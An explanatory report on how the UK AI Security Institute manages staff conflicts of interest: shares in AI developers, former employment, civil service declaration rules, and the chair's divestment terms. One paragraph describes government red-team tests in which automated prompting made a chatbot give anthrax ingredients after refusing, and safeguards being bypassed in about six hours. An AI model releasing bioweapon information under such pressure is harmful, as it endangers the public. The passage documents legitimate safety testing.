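# Shares in AI developers and past jobs at them: how the UK AI Safety Institute handled its staff's conflicts of interest

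## The institute, its recruits and the conflict of interest

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests advanced AI models for dangers, including whether they can help with cyberattacks or with making chemical or biological weapons. The models come from AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the institute's leaders and researchers used to work at these companies. A tester who arrives from a developer may still own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back, and any of these could affect their judgement of whether the company's next model is safe. Such ties are conflicts of interest even if the tester never acts on them, because the term covers any private interest that could influence how someone does a public job, or that an outsider could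 reasonably suspect of doing so.

One argument for a public institute was that AI developers had a conflict of interest in testing their own models. Until 2023 such tests were possible only inside the companies, which had a commercial reason to press ahead whatever the results, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" in a New York Times article of May 2026, carried by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Hiring staff from the companies brings back some of that conflict.

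### From taskforce to institute

The government set up the institute in spring 2023 as a small taskforce modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. It was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, until Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

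The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement later that month promised tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and the cabinet. The Cabinet Office will presumably also take over responsibility for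 policing the staff's interests.

### Access by consent

AISI has no regulatory power, and its access to unreleased models began with a voluntary agreement. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let officials examine new models before release.

The companies' agreement was vague. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request once they realised that the tests they wanted would work through a chat interface. AISI would still be running its tests on the companies' computers, which raised the worry that a company could watch them and might adjust its model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed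 to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. The second promise also has some bearing on the staff's conflicts of interest, because a company that does not know who tested its model cannot easily reward or punish that person.

By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. Developers still give AISI access voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not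 announce any requirement to accept it.

The New York Times article reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. AISI's *About* page claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may describe different companies or different times. If the newspaper is right, hiring people who have worked at a developer is one of the few ways AISI can learn how these models are made, which is a good reason to hire them.

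The institute as a whole is also under pressure to keep the companies' goodwill. TIME reported that officials came to believe that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than winning an argument with them, because AISI could not do its job without their models. Rules about staff and their shares do not address that pressure, because they deal with individual testers, whose work leaves a good deal of room for judgement.

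Testers have to decide how long to go on, which tricks to try and how serious an answer is. In a test from May 2026, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, a deadly bioweapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In another case the same red team, a group that simulates attacks on a system, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A team that stopped after five hours might have reported that the safeguards held. Other tests leave less to discretion. AISI also measures how quickly models complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours, but people still choose the task and write up the result.

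### Who came from where

The table lists the best-known recruits from developers, investment and the university most closely involved, together with the present director.

| Person | Background | Part in AISI | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor, early backer of Anthropic | Co-founder and chair | Chair (July 2026) |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, where she led the governance team | Chief technology officer; also the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 | Vice-chair (announced September 2026) |
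| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Research director from early 2024, later chief scientist | Former chief scientist (2026) |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford, Google DeepMind | Joined the research team in early 2024 | Research director, on AISI's website |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director | Former research director |
| Henry de Zoete | Entrepreneur and investor in start-ups | Helped to set up AISI as the prime minister's AI adviser, 2023–24 | Director (from August 2026) |

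Irving made the most direct move from a company the institute tests to the institute itself. He was still a safety researcher at Google DeepMind when the government announced his appointment, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, and he had earlier spent two years on OpenAI's technical staff. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now lists him and Gal as former office-holders.

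In September 2026, Leung gave up her two full-time roles, as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security and take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

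The directors' backgrounds have differed from those of the other recruits. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a senior post in DSIT in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his interim successor was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointments of de Zoete and of Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer. Burnikell had worked at the institute since it was a taskforce.

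De Zoete has not worked for a large AI developer, but he is an angel investor, meaning he puts his own money into young companies. He has made over a hundred such investments, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, which does not name the companies. His investments are therefore probably a more useful place to look for a conflict of interest than his past jobs.

### Four ties that could bias a tester

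The most obvious tie between recruits and their former employers is money. Developers often pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares, or rights to shares or their value. Equity vests over several years, and employees who leave usually keep what has vested and lose the rest. A researcher who left a developer with vested shares might now test its next model. If she finds a serious fault, the launch may be delayed and her shares may lose value. The shares could also bias her when she tests a rival's model, since a bad result might help the company she part-owns.

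Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 the New York Times expected that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, 225 times higher, a stake worth $10,000 at the beginning of 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, less any dilution from shares the company issued later.

Loyalty to a past employer can bias someone who owns no shares in the company. Suppose a researcher spent three years building the safety filters for a company's chatbot, and AISI then asks him whether the new version works. He likes the people who made it and believes in the method, so he may read an unclear result as a pass. A former employee who left on bad terms may judge the filters too harshly.

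Sometimes a recruit is still employed by a developer. An engineer may come to AISI for a year while her company keeps paying her salary, and her manager there will decide on her promotion when she returns. Even if she owns no shares, she has reason to worry that a harsh report might hurt her career.

The hope of a future job at a developer can create a similar conflict of interest for staff who have never had ties to one. A young academic whose contract at AISI ends in six months may want to join the company whose model he is testing, and may soften a finding to protect his chances. The risk is real because some of the institute's staff, according to The Star, describe their time in government as a "tour of duty", which implies a temporary stint, and the developers are the obvious next employers.

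### Status and remedies

The rules that apply to a person depend on how the government has engaged them. Civil servants are employees of the state and must follow the Civil Service Code, which sets standards of behaviour. Direct ministerial appointees, such as AISI's chair, are chosen by a minister for an advisory or leading role outside the ordinary civil service. Secondees work at AISI temporarily while remaining employees of another body. Contractors provide services under a consulting contract and do not join the staff. AISI's careers page mentions secondments and consulting contracts alongside ordinary employment, so one research team may include people on different terms.

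Employment status also does not determine how much work a person does elsewhere. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that de Zoete joined DSIT as an adviser in March 2026 as a part-time civil servant, and kept a visiting fellowship at Oxford and a seat on the board of a public education body.

Governments have four usual remedies for conflicts of this kind:

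- A person can declare an interest to the employer or appointing department, so that someone in authority knows about it.
- The owner of a holding can sell it or give it up, which is called divestment; Hogarth did this with his Anthropic stake.
- Someone with an interest in a company can take no part in work on that company, which is called recusal.
- A leaver can wait before taking a job with a company, or accept limits on what the new job involves, under the government's business appointment rules.

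Declaring an interest does not remove the conflict, but it is the first step towards the other remedies. Selling shares removes the financial stake but does not affect old friendships. A waiting period before joining a developer reduces the influence of a possible future job, though not that of a past one. Recusal can deal with almost any tie to a particular company, but it excludes the person who may know that company's models best.

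### What a recruit gives up

AISI cannot match the developers' pay, which makes its recruits' conflicts of interest harder to handle. In early 2024 it had 24 researchers and hoped to triple the number within the year. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for a new director, put its staff at about 200, over 100 of them technical. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 probably covers only technical staff.

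The same article reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. For technical staff, that includes a "technical talent allowance" on top of the ordinary civil service salary. The director's post paid £100,000 to £162,500, at most £17,500 more than the top rate for researchers. Many of the staff had turned down or left packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times AISI's top rate for researchers, though such packages often include equity that vests over several years. AISI's budget of £66 million a year is large for a body of this kind, so salaries seem to be limited by what the civil service can pay one person.

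Recruits who have to sell their shares have already taken a large pay cut, and if the company keeps growing, selling can cost them far more than the salary they gave up. A strict rule may therefore keep out the researchers AISI most needs. This is the best argument for leniency, and it has some force, because a developer also benefits when the people testing its model do not understand it well enough to break it.

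One argument for strict conflict-of-interest rules is that outsiders can check little of AISI's work. AISI often does not publish the results of its evaluations or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. When the evidence is private, the public has to rely on the people who saw it, so their independence matters more than it would at a laboratory that published everything. The advertisement for the director's job asked for someone capable of "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust", and offered a salary lower than many engineers at the companies earn.

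## What a researcher with shares in an AI developer must declare and do

A researcher who joins AISI as a civil servant may keep shares in an AI developer under the general rules, but she must declare them before the department offers her the job. If the shares conflict with her work, she must either stop that work or get rid of them. The department can order her to sell, although no civil service-wide rule requires it to. These rules cover civil servants of every grade at AISI, but not the chair, who agreed separate terms with the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior official.

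### Where the rules come from

The most general rules are in *The Civil Service code*, which is based on a 2010 Act of Parliament and forms part of every civil servant's contract. Under the code, civil servants must not use information from their work to further private interests, let the prospect of personal gain influence them, or ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice. The code does not mention shares. A tester with a stake in OpenAI therefore breaks it only if she lets the stake affect her work. This is very hard to establish, because if she interprets an unclear result in OpenAI's favour, her colleagues cannot tell whether the shares influenced her, and she may not know herself.

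The *Civil Service management code* (2013, current text from November 2016) contains the rules departments must follow when setting their staff's terms of employment. Section 4.3 lets civil servants invest freely unless the nature of their work requires limits, but they must not take part in any decision that could affect the value of their investments. They must also declare any holding that they could use their official position to advance, and follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing it.

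The wording of the ban on taking part in decisions suits an official who awards contracts better than an AISI researcher who runs experiments. Testers make decisions too, such as ending a test after five hours instead of six. But because AISI cannot stop a launch, a tester could argue, though weakly, that none of her decisions affects the share price.

That argument is much weaker under the Cabinet Office's guidance for departments, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*. The guidance defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk to someone's ability to "apply judgement or act in one role" because of another interest. Testing a model takes judgement, so the definition covers it whether or not a formal decision follows. The guidance applies to both permanent and fixed-term staff.

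The Cabinet Office first published this guidance in June 2022 and last updated it in November 2024. The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) reports that many public bodies told auditors they had changed their systems in response. This suggests that they took the guidance seriously, though they could still make poor decisions under the new systems.

DSIT said in its 2025–26 annual report that it had its own policy, which followed both the management code and the Cabinet Office guidance. The central rules apply to every department, so they still cover AISI after its move to the Cabinet Office, but the forms and the officials who handle them may change.

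### What she has to declare

Staff must declare any outside interest that could be relevant to their work. Under the Cabinet Office guidance, this includes shares in any business in which the person's team, directorate or, where appropriate, department has an interest. A researcher should therefore declare shares in any developer whose models AISI tests, or in its parent company, even if her own team never works on those models. The guidance lists previous jobs separately, and they matter most in someone's early years in the civil service. A recruit who sold all her shares in a former employer before joining AISI still has to declare that she worked there.

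The management code also covers the holdings of a researcher's spouse or partner and children, and the guidance adds parents, siblings and close friends, as far as she can reasonably know about their interests. If her husband works at Anthropic and receives shares as part of his pay, she should declare them. AISI does not employ him and cannot order him to sell, so the practical remedy would be to change her work.

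None of these documents sets a minimum value for the shares that staff must declare. Suppose a researcher has £50,000 in a fund that tracks the world's stock markets, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes up 4% of the fund. Her stake in Alphabet is £2,000, and a 10% fall in its share price would cost her £200. Her manager would probably decide this is too little to matter. A stake of £20,000 is harder to judge without a figure in the rules.

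The researcher first judges which interests are relevant, though the guidance encourages staff to declare an interest when in doubt. American private companies do not generally publish shareholder lists, so a line manager has no easy way to find a holding that a recruit leaves out. Staff who fail to declare a relevant interest can face disciplinary action. A colleague who suspects a breach of the Civil Service Code can report it to a manager or to an official the department has named to handle such concerns. In DSIT's 2025 staff survey, 71% of staff were confident that the department would properly investigate concerns raised under the code.

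### When, and to whom

Departments must deal with conflicts of interest before they hire anyone. Successful candidates declare their interests between the interview and the job offer, as do people coming on secondment. DSIT's checklist for new starters also included a check for conflicts of interest. After joining, staff must declare new interests as soon as they arise and repeat the process when they change roles.

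The declaration normally goes to the researcher's line manager. Staff should also be able to get advice on sensitive matters from the human resources director or the Permanent Secretary's office. At DSIT, managers reviewed each declaration, agreed any action with the member of staff and sent the result to a central team.

Senior civil servants must confirm once a year that their declarations are up to date, even if they have nothing to declare. The department's audit and risk committee scrutinises these returns. The guidance does not require yearly confirmation from lower grades, but departments should send regular reminders to all staff.

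Rank is a poor guide to who has a conflict of interest at AISI. AISI's job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* offered a salary of £81,000 to £117,800. Deputy directors are senior civil servants, so whoever took that post has to make the yearly declaration. A researcher who earns £145,000 for testing unreleased models may not be a senior civil servant, yet she is more likely to own shares in the company that built them.

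The lack of a yearly check matters because private shares can rise in value quickly. A manager who dismissed a small holding of Anthropic shares as trivial in early 2023 might see it very differently now that the company has grown. The researcher might not realise she should raise the matter again, because she had acquired no new shares.

### Who decides, and whether she can be forced to sell

The line manager usually decides what to do about a declaration. Under the Cabinet Office guidance, the manager first considers whether the interest is relevant and then whether it creates an actual, potential or perceived conflict:

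- An actual conflict exists when an interest that someone already has creates a risk to her judgement.
- A potential conflict is one that could affect her judgement in the future.
- A perceived conflict is one that a reasonable person could think affects her judgement, even if it does not.

The manager has to remove an actual conflict. The guidance's examples are changing the researcher's responsibilities, keeping her out of a decision, selling the holding and ending a role. If the conflict is potential or perceived, the researcher can carry on as long as the manager takes effective steps to reduce the risk, such as monitoring her work more closely or telling the others involved about her interest.

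The classification therefore largely determines how strict the remedy is. A researcher who owns OpenAI shares and tests OpenAI's next model seems to have an actual conflict, because she holds the shares now and the test requires her judgement. If she studies how hospitals use chatbots in general, her manager could reasonably classify the conflict as potential or perceived. Designing a test that AISI will later use on every developer's model falls between these cases, and sensible managers could disagree about how to classify it.

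Line managers are a convenient choice to decide these cases because they know the researcher's daily work. But a manager who needs her for an urgent test has a reason to prefer a mild remedy, and at AISI the manager may have come from the same company. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that a second colleague check the decision and by allowing an independent decision-maker in some cases. Managers should consider how they would explain the decision to a judge or defend it in public. If the manager and the researcher cannot agree, the case can be referred to the Permanent Secretary, and the department makes the final decision.

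These rules don't require every civil servant with shares in an AI developer to sell them. But the department can order an individual to sell, because the management code requires staff to follow the department's instructions on disposing of shares. The department can also refuse to appoint someone until she has resolved a conflict of interest.

For some jobs, selling the shares may be the only workable remedy. *Chief Research Officer*, another AISI job advertisement, describes someone who chooses the institute's technical priorities and represents the government in its dealings with AI developers. A chief research officer with shares in Anthropic could stay out of a single test of an Anthropic model. Staying out of every decision about priorities that affected Anthropic or its competitors would be much harder, and would mean not really doing the job.

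### Which kinds of equity she can sell

An instruction to sell is useful only if the researcher is able to sell, and this depends on the kind of equity she has.

Alphabet is listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, so a former Google DeepMind employee can normally sell her shares on any trading day. The main obstacle is insider dealing law, which makes it a crime to trade on certain confidential information that would affect the share price. If a researcher learns from a test that Google's next model has a serious fault and then sells her Alphabet shares, she could be breaking that law even if AISI told her to sell. She should therefore sell before she sees any test results.

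Shares in a private company have no public market, and the company can usually block a sale to an outsider. Most employees have to wait for the company to organise a sale, often called a tender offer, in which the company or its investors buy shares at a set price. The company decides when the sale happens, who can take part and how much each person can sell. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when AISI hired its first researchers in 2023 and 2024. When a private company joins a stock exchange, its shares become as easy to sell as Alphabet's, though existing shareholders often have to wait several months.

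An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. At many companies, people who leave lose their options unless they use them within a short period, often 90 days. A recruit could therefore have to decide whether to put her savings into a developer's shares just before she starts testing its models. A share unit is a promise of a share at a later date. In a private company, that date may not come until the company joins a stock exchange or another company buys it, so the holder has nothing to sell until then.

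For several years OpenAI paid employees in profit participation units, which gave them a claim on the company's future profits instead of ordinary shares. Holders could generally sell them only in sales that OpenAI organised. Like a share, a unit gains value when OpenAI's prospects improve, so it creates the same conflict of interest. The guidance does not name these units, but its category of financial interests is broad enough to include them.

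Employees usually lose unvested share awards when they leave a developer, so most recruits no longer hold any. An award may continue to vest if the recruit is on leave or secondment and still employed by the developer. She cannot sell the shares before they vest, and they will vest only if the developer keeps her on. She can resolve the conflict by giving up the award or by not working on the developer's models.

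Company-run sales are also a problem because a researcher needs the company's cooperation to sell her shares. If she publishes a harsh report in March, she may worry that the company will leave her out of its sale in June. An order from AISI to sell as soon as possible would make her more dependent on the company until the sale. Developers have agreed that testers need not identify themselves, which offers some protection, but a company may be able to guess that a former employee now at AISI worked on the test.

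### An invented example: £200,000 of private shares

Suppose a researcher leaves a private AI developer for AISI, still holding vested shares in the company worth £200,000, and AISI wants her to test its next model. Assume that a report of a serious fault would lower the shares' value by 10% and a clean report would raise it by 10%. Real effects might be much smaller, but that would not change how the remedies compare.

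If she keeps the shares and runs the test, she will be £40,000 better off if her report is clean than if it is bad, a difference of more than a quarter of AISI's top salary for researchers. The table shows how the available remedies change her position, ignoring tax.

| What she does | Her loss if the report is bad | Her gain if the report is clean | Does she test the company's model? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
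| Keeps all the shares | £20,000 | £20,000 | Yes |
| Sells all the shares | £0 | £0 | Yes |
| Sells one-fifth, the most the company allows | £16,000 | £16,000 | Yes |
| Keeps the shares and steps back | £20,000 | £20,000 | No |
| Keeps the shares but gives away any gain | £20,000 | £0 | Yes |

A researcher who sells all her shares no longer has a financial incentive to favour the company. But if she sells £200,000 of shares and the company triples in value over the next two years, she will have missed a gain of £400,000, and that prospect may persuade her to turn down the job. If the company lets her sell only one-fifth of her shares, most of the incentive remains, and AISI also needs to keep her off the test.

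If the researcher keeps her shares and steps back from work on her old company, she still gains or loses money as its share price moves, but she no longer writes the report that could move it. Her other work can still affect her wealth. If she tests a rival's model, and a bad result would raise the value of her shares by 2%, she would gain £4,000 from finding a fault. She could also help to design a test that AISI later uses on her old company's models. To remove these incentives, she would also have to step back from testing rivals and from work on shared methods, which might leave her with little to do.

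Promising to give away any gain removes only half of the incentive. If *V* is the value of her shares when she eventually sells them, she keeps whichever is lower, *V* or £200,000:

amount she keeps = min(*V*, £200,000)

If the shares rise to £220,000, she gives away the £20,000 gain, but if they fall to £180,000, she bears the whole loss. She therefore has no financial reason to help the company grow, but still has a financial reason to protect it from a damaging report.

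This remaining incentive weakens if the company does well. Once her shares are worth £600,000, a 10% fall reduces them to £540,000, and she still keeps £200,000. The promise is therefore least effective on her first day, when any fall in value costs her money. It is also less effective if the gain goes to a charity she founded, because she may then want the shares to rise almost as much as if she were keeping the money.

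A promise to give away any gain on her shares would not by itself allow her to test her old company's model. The guidance requires her manager to remove an actual conflict, and she could still lose money if the shares fell. The promise could be a useful extra safeguard if she cannot sell and has already stepped back from work on the company. The best arrangement for AISI is for her to sell all her shares before she sees any confidential results, because it can then use her knowledge of the company's models without her having a financial stake in the outcome.

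### What is known about AISI's own staff

The published documents describe the process AISI's researchers should follow but give little information about its results. The account of conflicts of interest in DSIT's annual report does not give the number of staff who declared shares in AI developers, sold them or changed their work because of them, so managers may have required many sales or none.

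The annual report lists paid outside jobs held by senior civil servants. The 2025–26 list had six people, including Henry de Zoete, now AISI's director, who had a paid role at ImpactEd Group. The list covers only employment, so it would not include his investments in young companies or a former engineer's shares in OpenAI.

Researchers are also not included in the registers of interests that DSIT (2024) published, which cover members of its boards and committees and people whom ministers appointed directly. A researcher could therefore have declared all her shares and followed all her manager's instructions without any of it becoming public.

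In November 2026, AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, did not mention shareholdings or other outside interests. It did say that some jobs require national security vetting, which usually calls for at least two years of recent UK residence, or ten or more at the highest level. It also said that AISI could hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs.

AISI may still have raised conflicts of interest when it hired people. The Cabinet Office guidance requires departments to tell candidates during recruitment that they will discuss possible conflicts with those who are successful, but departments can do this in a full job advertisement, an application form or a conversation after the interview. Candidates would benefit from learning about the rules earlier. Someone with £200,000 of shares that she cannot sell for a year needs to know whether AISI will hire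 her, and which models she could work on, before she resigns from her current job.

A past job at an AI developer is weak evidence that a researcher owns shares in it. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung both worked at OpenAI before they joined AISI, but people who leave a developer may have sold their equity, lost it or never received any. Scientific papers can provide better evidence, because many journals ask authors to declare competing financial interests. Even a full declaration would not show whether a researcher's manager at AISI had asked her to sell the shares or kept her away from the company's models.

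## The agreements with the chair and the vice-chair

Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford both ran investment businesses while they held posts at AISI. Hogarth, a partner in the venture capital fund Plural, has been the chair since June 2023. Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023 and was its vice-chair before Jade Leung took that title.

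Ministers appointed both men directly, so the rules for civil servants did not cover them. The code of conduct for board members of public bodies required them to declare any interests, their own or their close family's, that could conflict with their duties or appear to. Each man agreed terms with DSIT on what he had to do about those interests. Hogarth had to sell his shares in companies directly related to AISI's work. The terms that DSIT has published for Clifford come from his other government jobs. Those in his register date from his time as the prime minister's adviser on AI. They let him keep nearly all his shares but restricted his trading in them.

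### What Hogarth had to sell

When the government announced Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology names the companies in his register of interests, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

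Under the agreement, Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to AISI's work. Four of his holdings were in scope:

- Anthropic, whose models AISI tests
- Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety
- Lakera, which makes software to protect AI models from attack
- Stability AI, known for its image generator, Stable Diffusion

He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his shares in Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for businesses and government, even though it was out of scope. The register lists no reason for this. One possible reason is that Faculty was likely to bid for government contracts, and owning part of it would have kept him out of decisions about them.

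Hogarth kept his shares in Stability AI but "made arrangements such that he will receive no personal financial gain" from them. The register does not describe the arrangements, which leaves the meaning of "gain" unclear. If he gave up all the money the shares might bring him, he has no financial interest in the company. If he gave up only the increase in their value since June 2023, he could still lose money when the company does badly, like the researcher in the earlier example who promised to give away her profit.

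He also declared shares in other companies to the Permanent Secretary. The department decided that these shares had nothing to do with AISI's work and attached no conditions to them. The register does not name these holdings, but it lists six companies of which he was a director, including Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical networks for AI data centres.

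The scope was therefore much narrower than the AI industry. That is reasonable for an institute that tests the most capable models, because a bad report on Claude would hardly affect the value of a content-moderation company. But young companies often change their business, and one that only used other people's models in 2023 might be training its own by 2025. AISI's work also changed. The 2023 announcement promised "regular checks and controls" to keep up with such changes, but the government has not published the results of any.

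### What else Hogarth agreed to

Hogarth must take no part in AISI's procurement decisions if he has a financial interest in a company involved. This rule applies whether or not the company is in scope, so it is the main protection against conflicts from the shares he kept. For example, if he part-owned a company bidding to write test questions for AISI, he would have to leave the choice of contractor to others. The rule can work only if the officials running the purchase know what he owns.

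Hogarth also agreed not to share non-public information from his job with his outside interests. The published wording covers sharing information, but an investor can profit from information without sharing it. For example, an AISI test might show that an unreleased model can draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer while Plural is considering investing in a company that sells contract-drafting software. Hogarth could then vote against the investment without giving his reason.

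His undertaking about Plural would not prevent this. He can continue his normal work there, but he takes no part in decisions to buy or sell Plural's investments in companies directly within AISI's scope. The contract-drafting company would probably be out of scope. The register gives only the "principal requirements" of his agreement, so the full text may address this.

The sentence about Plural also refers to "any direct economic interest in such companies", and it is hard to tell whether Hogarth gave up that interest or only agreed to stay out of decisions about it. A venture fund's partners typically receive about 20% of its profits. If Plural made £20 million on a company in scope, its partners would share £4 million, and a partner with a quarter of that would receive £1 million. Hogarth would get nothing if he had given up his interest, but if he had only stayed out of the decisions,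 he could still receive his share and would have a reason to want the company to succeed.

### The exception for funds

The restriction on economic interests does not apply where Hogarth is "a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle". This means he has invested in a fund with other people, owns a small part of it and has no say in what it buys.

This exception makes practical sense because an investor in a fund cannot sell one company out of it and may not know everything the fund owns. Without the exception, Hogarth might have had to give up an ordinary pension because it included some Alphabet shares.

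However, the register sets no limit on the size of these investments. If someone has £200,000 in a specialist technology fund that has 5% of its money in Anthropic, £10,000 of their money is in Anthropic. Apart from the fund's fees, a rise in Anthropic's value benefits them about as much as if they owned £10,000 of its shares directly. Under the published terms, Hogarth would have had to sell shares he owned directly but could have kept an investment in the fund. There is no public evidence that he had an investment like this.

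### How the June 2023 price worked

The most unusual part of Hogarth's agreement set the price of the shares he sold at their value when he became chair in June 2023, even if they were worth more by the time he sold them. The register says this was to ensure he gained nothing from events after his appointment.

Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and the chair of AISI could affect their value during that time, for example by praising a company's approach to safety. Under this rule, he would not benefit if the price rose while he looked for a buyer, because he would receive the same amount whenever the shares sold. He could still keep any profit he had made before June 2023.

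The rule accounts for only part of what he gave up. Let *P* be the value of his shares in June 2023, *S* their value on the day he sold them and *L* the value they would have reached later:

total gain given up = (*S* − *P*) + (*L* − *S*)

Under the pricing rule, he gained nothing from the rise in the share price before the sale. He also missed the rise after the sale, as anyone who sells early does.

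The New York Times valuations in The Star were about $4 billion in early 2023 and possibly $900 billion in 2026. At those valuations, a hypothetical £10,000 stake would have grown to £2.25 million before dilution. The table uses these figures, treating the early 2023 value as the June price and ignoring tax and exchange rates. The seller receives £10,000 in every case.

| Value of the stake when sold | Rise taken away by the pricing rule | Later rise missed by selling |
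|---:|---:|---:|
| £10,000 | £0 | £2,240,000 |
| £20,000 | £10,000 | £2,230,000 |
| £40,000 | £30,000 | £2,210,000 |
| £154,000 | £144,000 | £2,096,000 |

Hogarth's register does not give the date of any sale, but its update of 24 February 2025 lists his Anthropic shares as sold. The Star reported that he sold them after he joined, and NTV's *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026), a Turkish news report, put the sale in 2023.

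That is enough to put a rough upper limit on the effect of the pricing rule. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big*. The last row of the table uses that valuation, which assumes he sold at the latest possible moment. Even then, the rule would account for only about 6% of the gain he gave up. Nearly all of that gain came after the sale, so he would have given up almost as much by selling at the market price.

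The register also leaves out the sums involved, the buyers and who received the difference between the two prices. If the shares had risen since June 2023, whoever bought them at the old price paid less than they were worth. If Anthropic bought them back, its remaining shareholders benefited. A sale to a friend or business partner could keep the profit among people close to the seller. Nothing in the public record suggests that this happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out from the register.

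It is also unclear what would have happened if the shares had fallen. Read literally, the rule gave Hogarth the June 2023 price whether the shares rose or fell, so he would have neither gained nor lost from the change. But no ordinary buyer would pay £10,000 for shares that had dropped to £6,000. Unless a buyer had already committed to the price, Hogarth would probably have had to accept less, and until the sale he would have had a financial reason to avoid bad news about the company.

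### What the Anthropic sale cost him

Anthropic has since listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, so they now have a public price. It sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

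VCCircle reports that Anthropic was valued at $4.5 billion in a 2023 funding round. This is probably closer to the price Hogarth received than the New York Times's figure for the beginning of that year. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 333 times higher, so an investor who had kept £10,000 of shares would have about £3.3 million before accounting for dilution.

Dilution makes a large difference, though. When a company issues new shares, each old share represents a smaller part of it, so the share price rises more slowly than the company's value. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* calculated that investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025, adjusted for a later split of each share into ten. Between then and the stock market listing, Anthropic's value rose about 24-fold but its share price rose only about 15-fold. Shares worth £10,000 in March 2025 would therefore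 have been worth about £148,000 at the listing, instead of £244,000.

The Times estimated that selling cost Hogarth at least $10 million, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. The size of his stake is not public, but it can be roughly inferred from the estimate. If The Times used a share price near $83, his shares would have been worth at least about $50,000 in mid-2023, allowing for dilution since March 2025. Earlier dilution would make that figure higher. The loss is partly theoretical because Anthropic's locked-up shares will become available only in stages, as The National reported.

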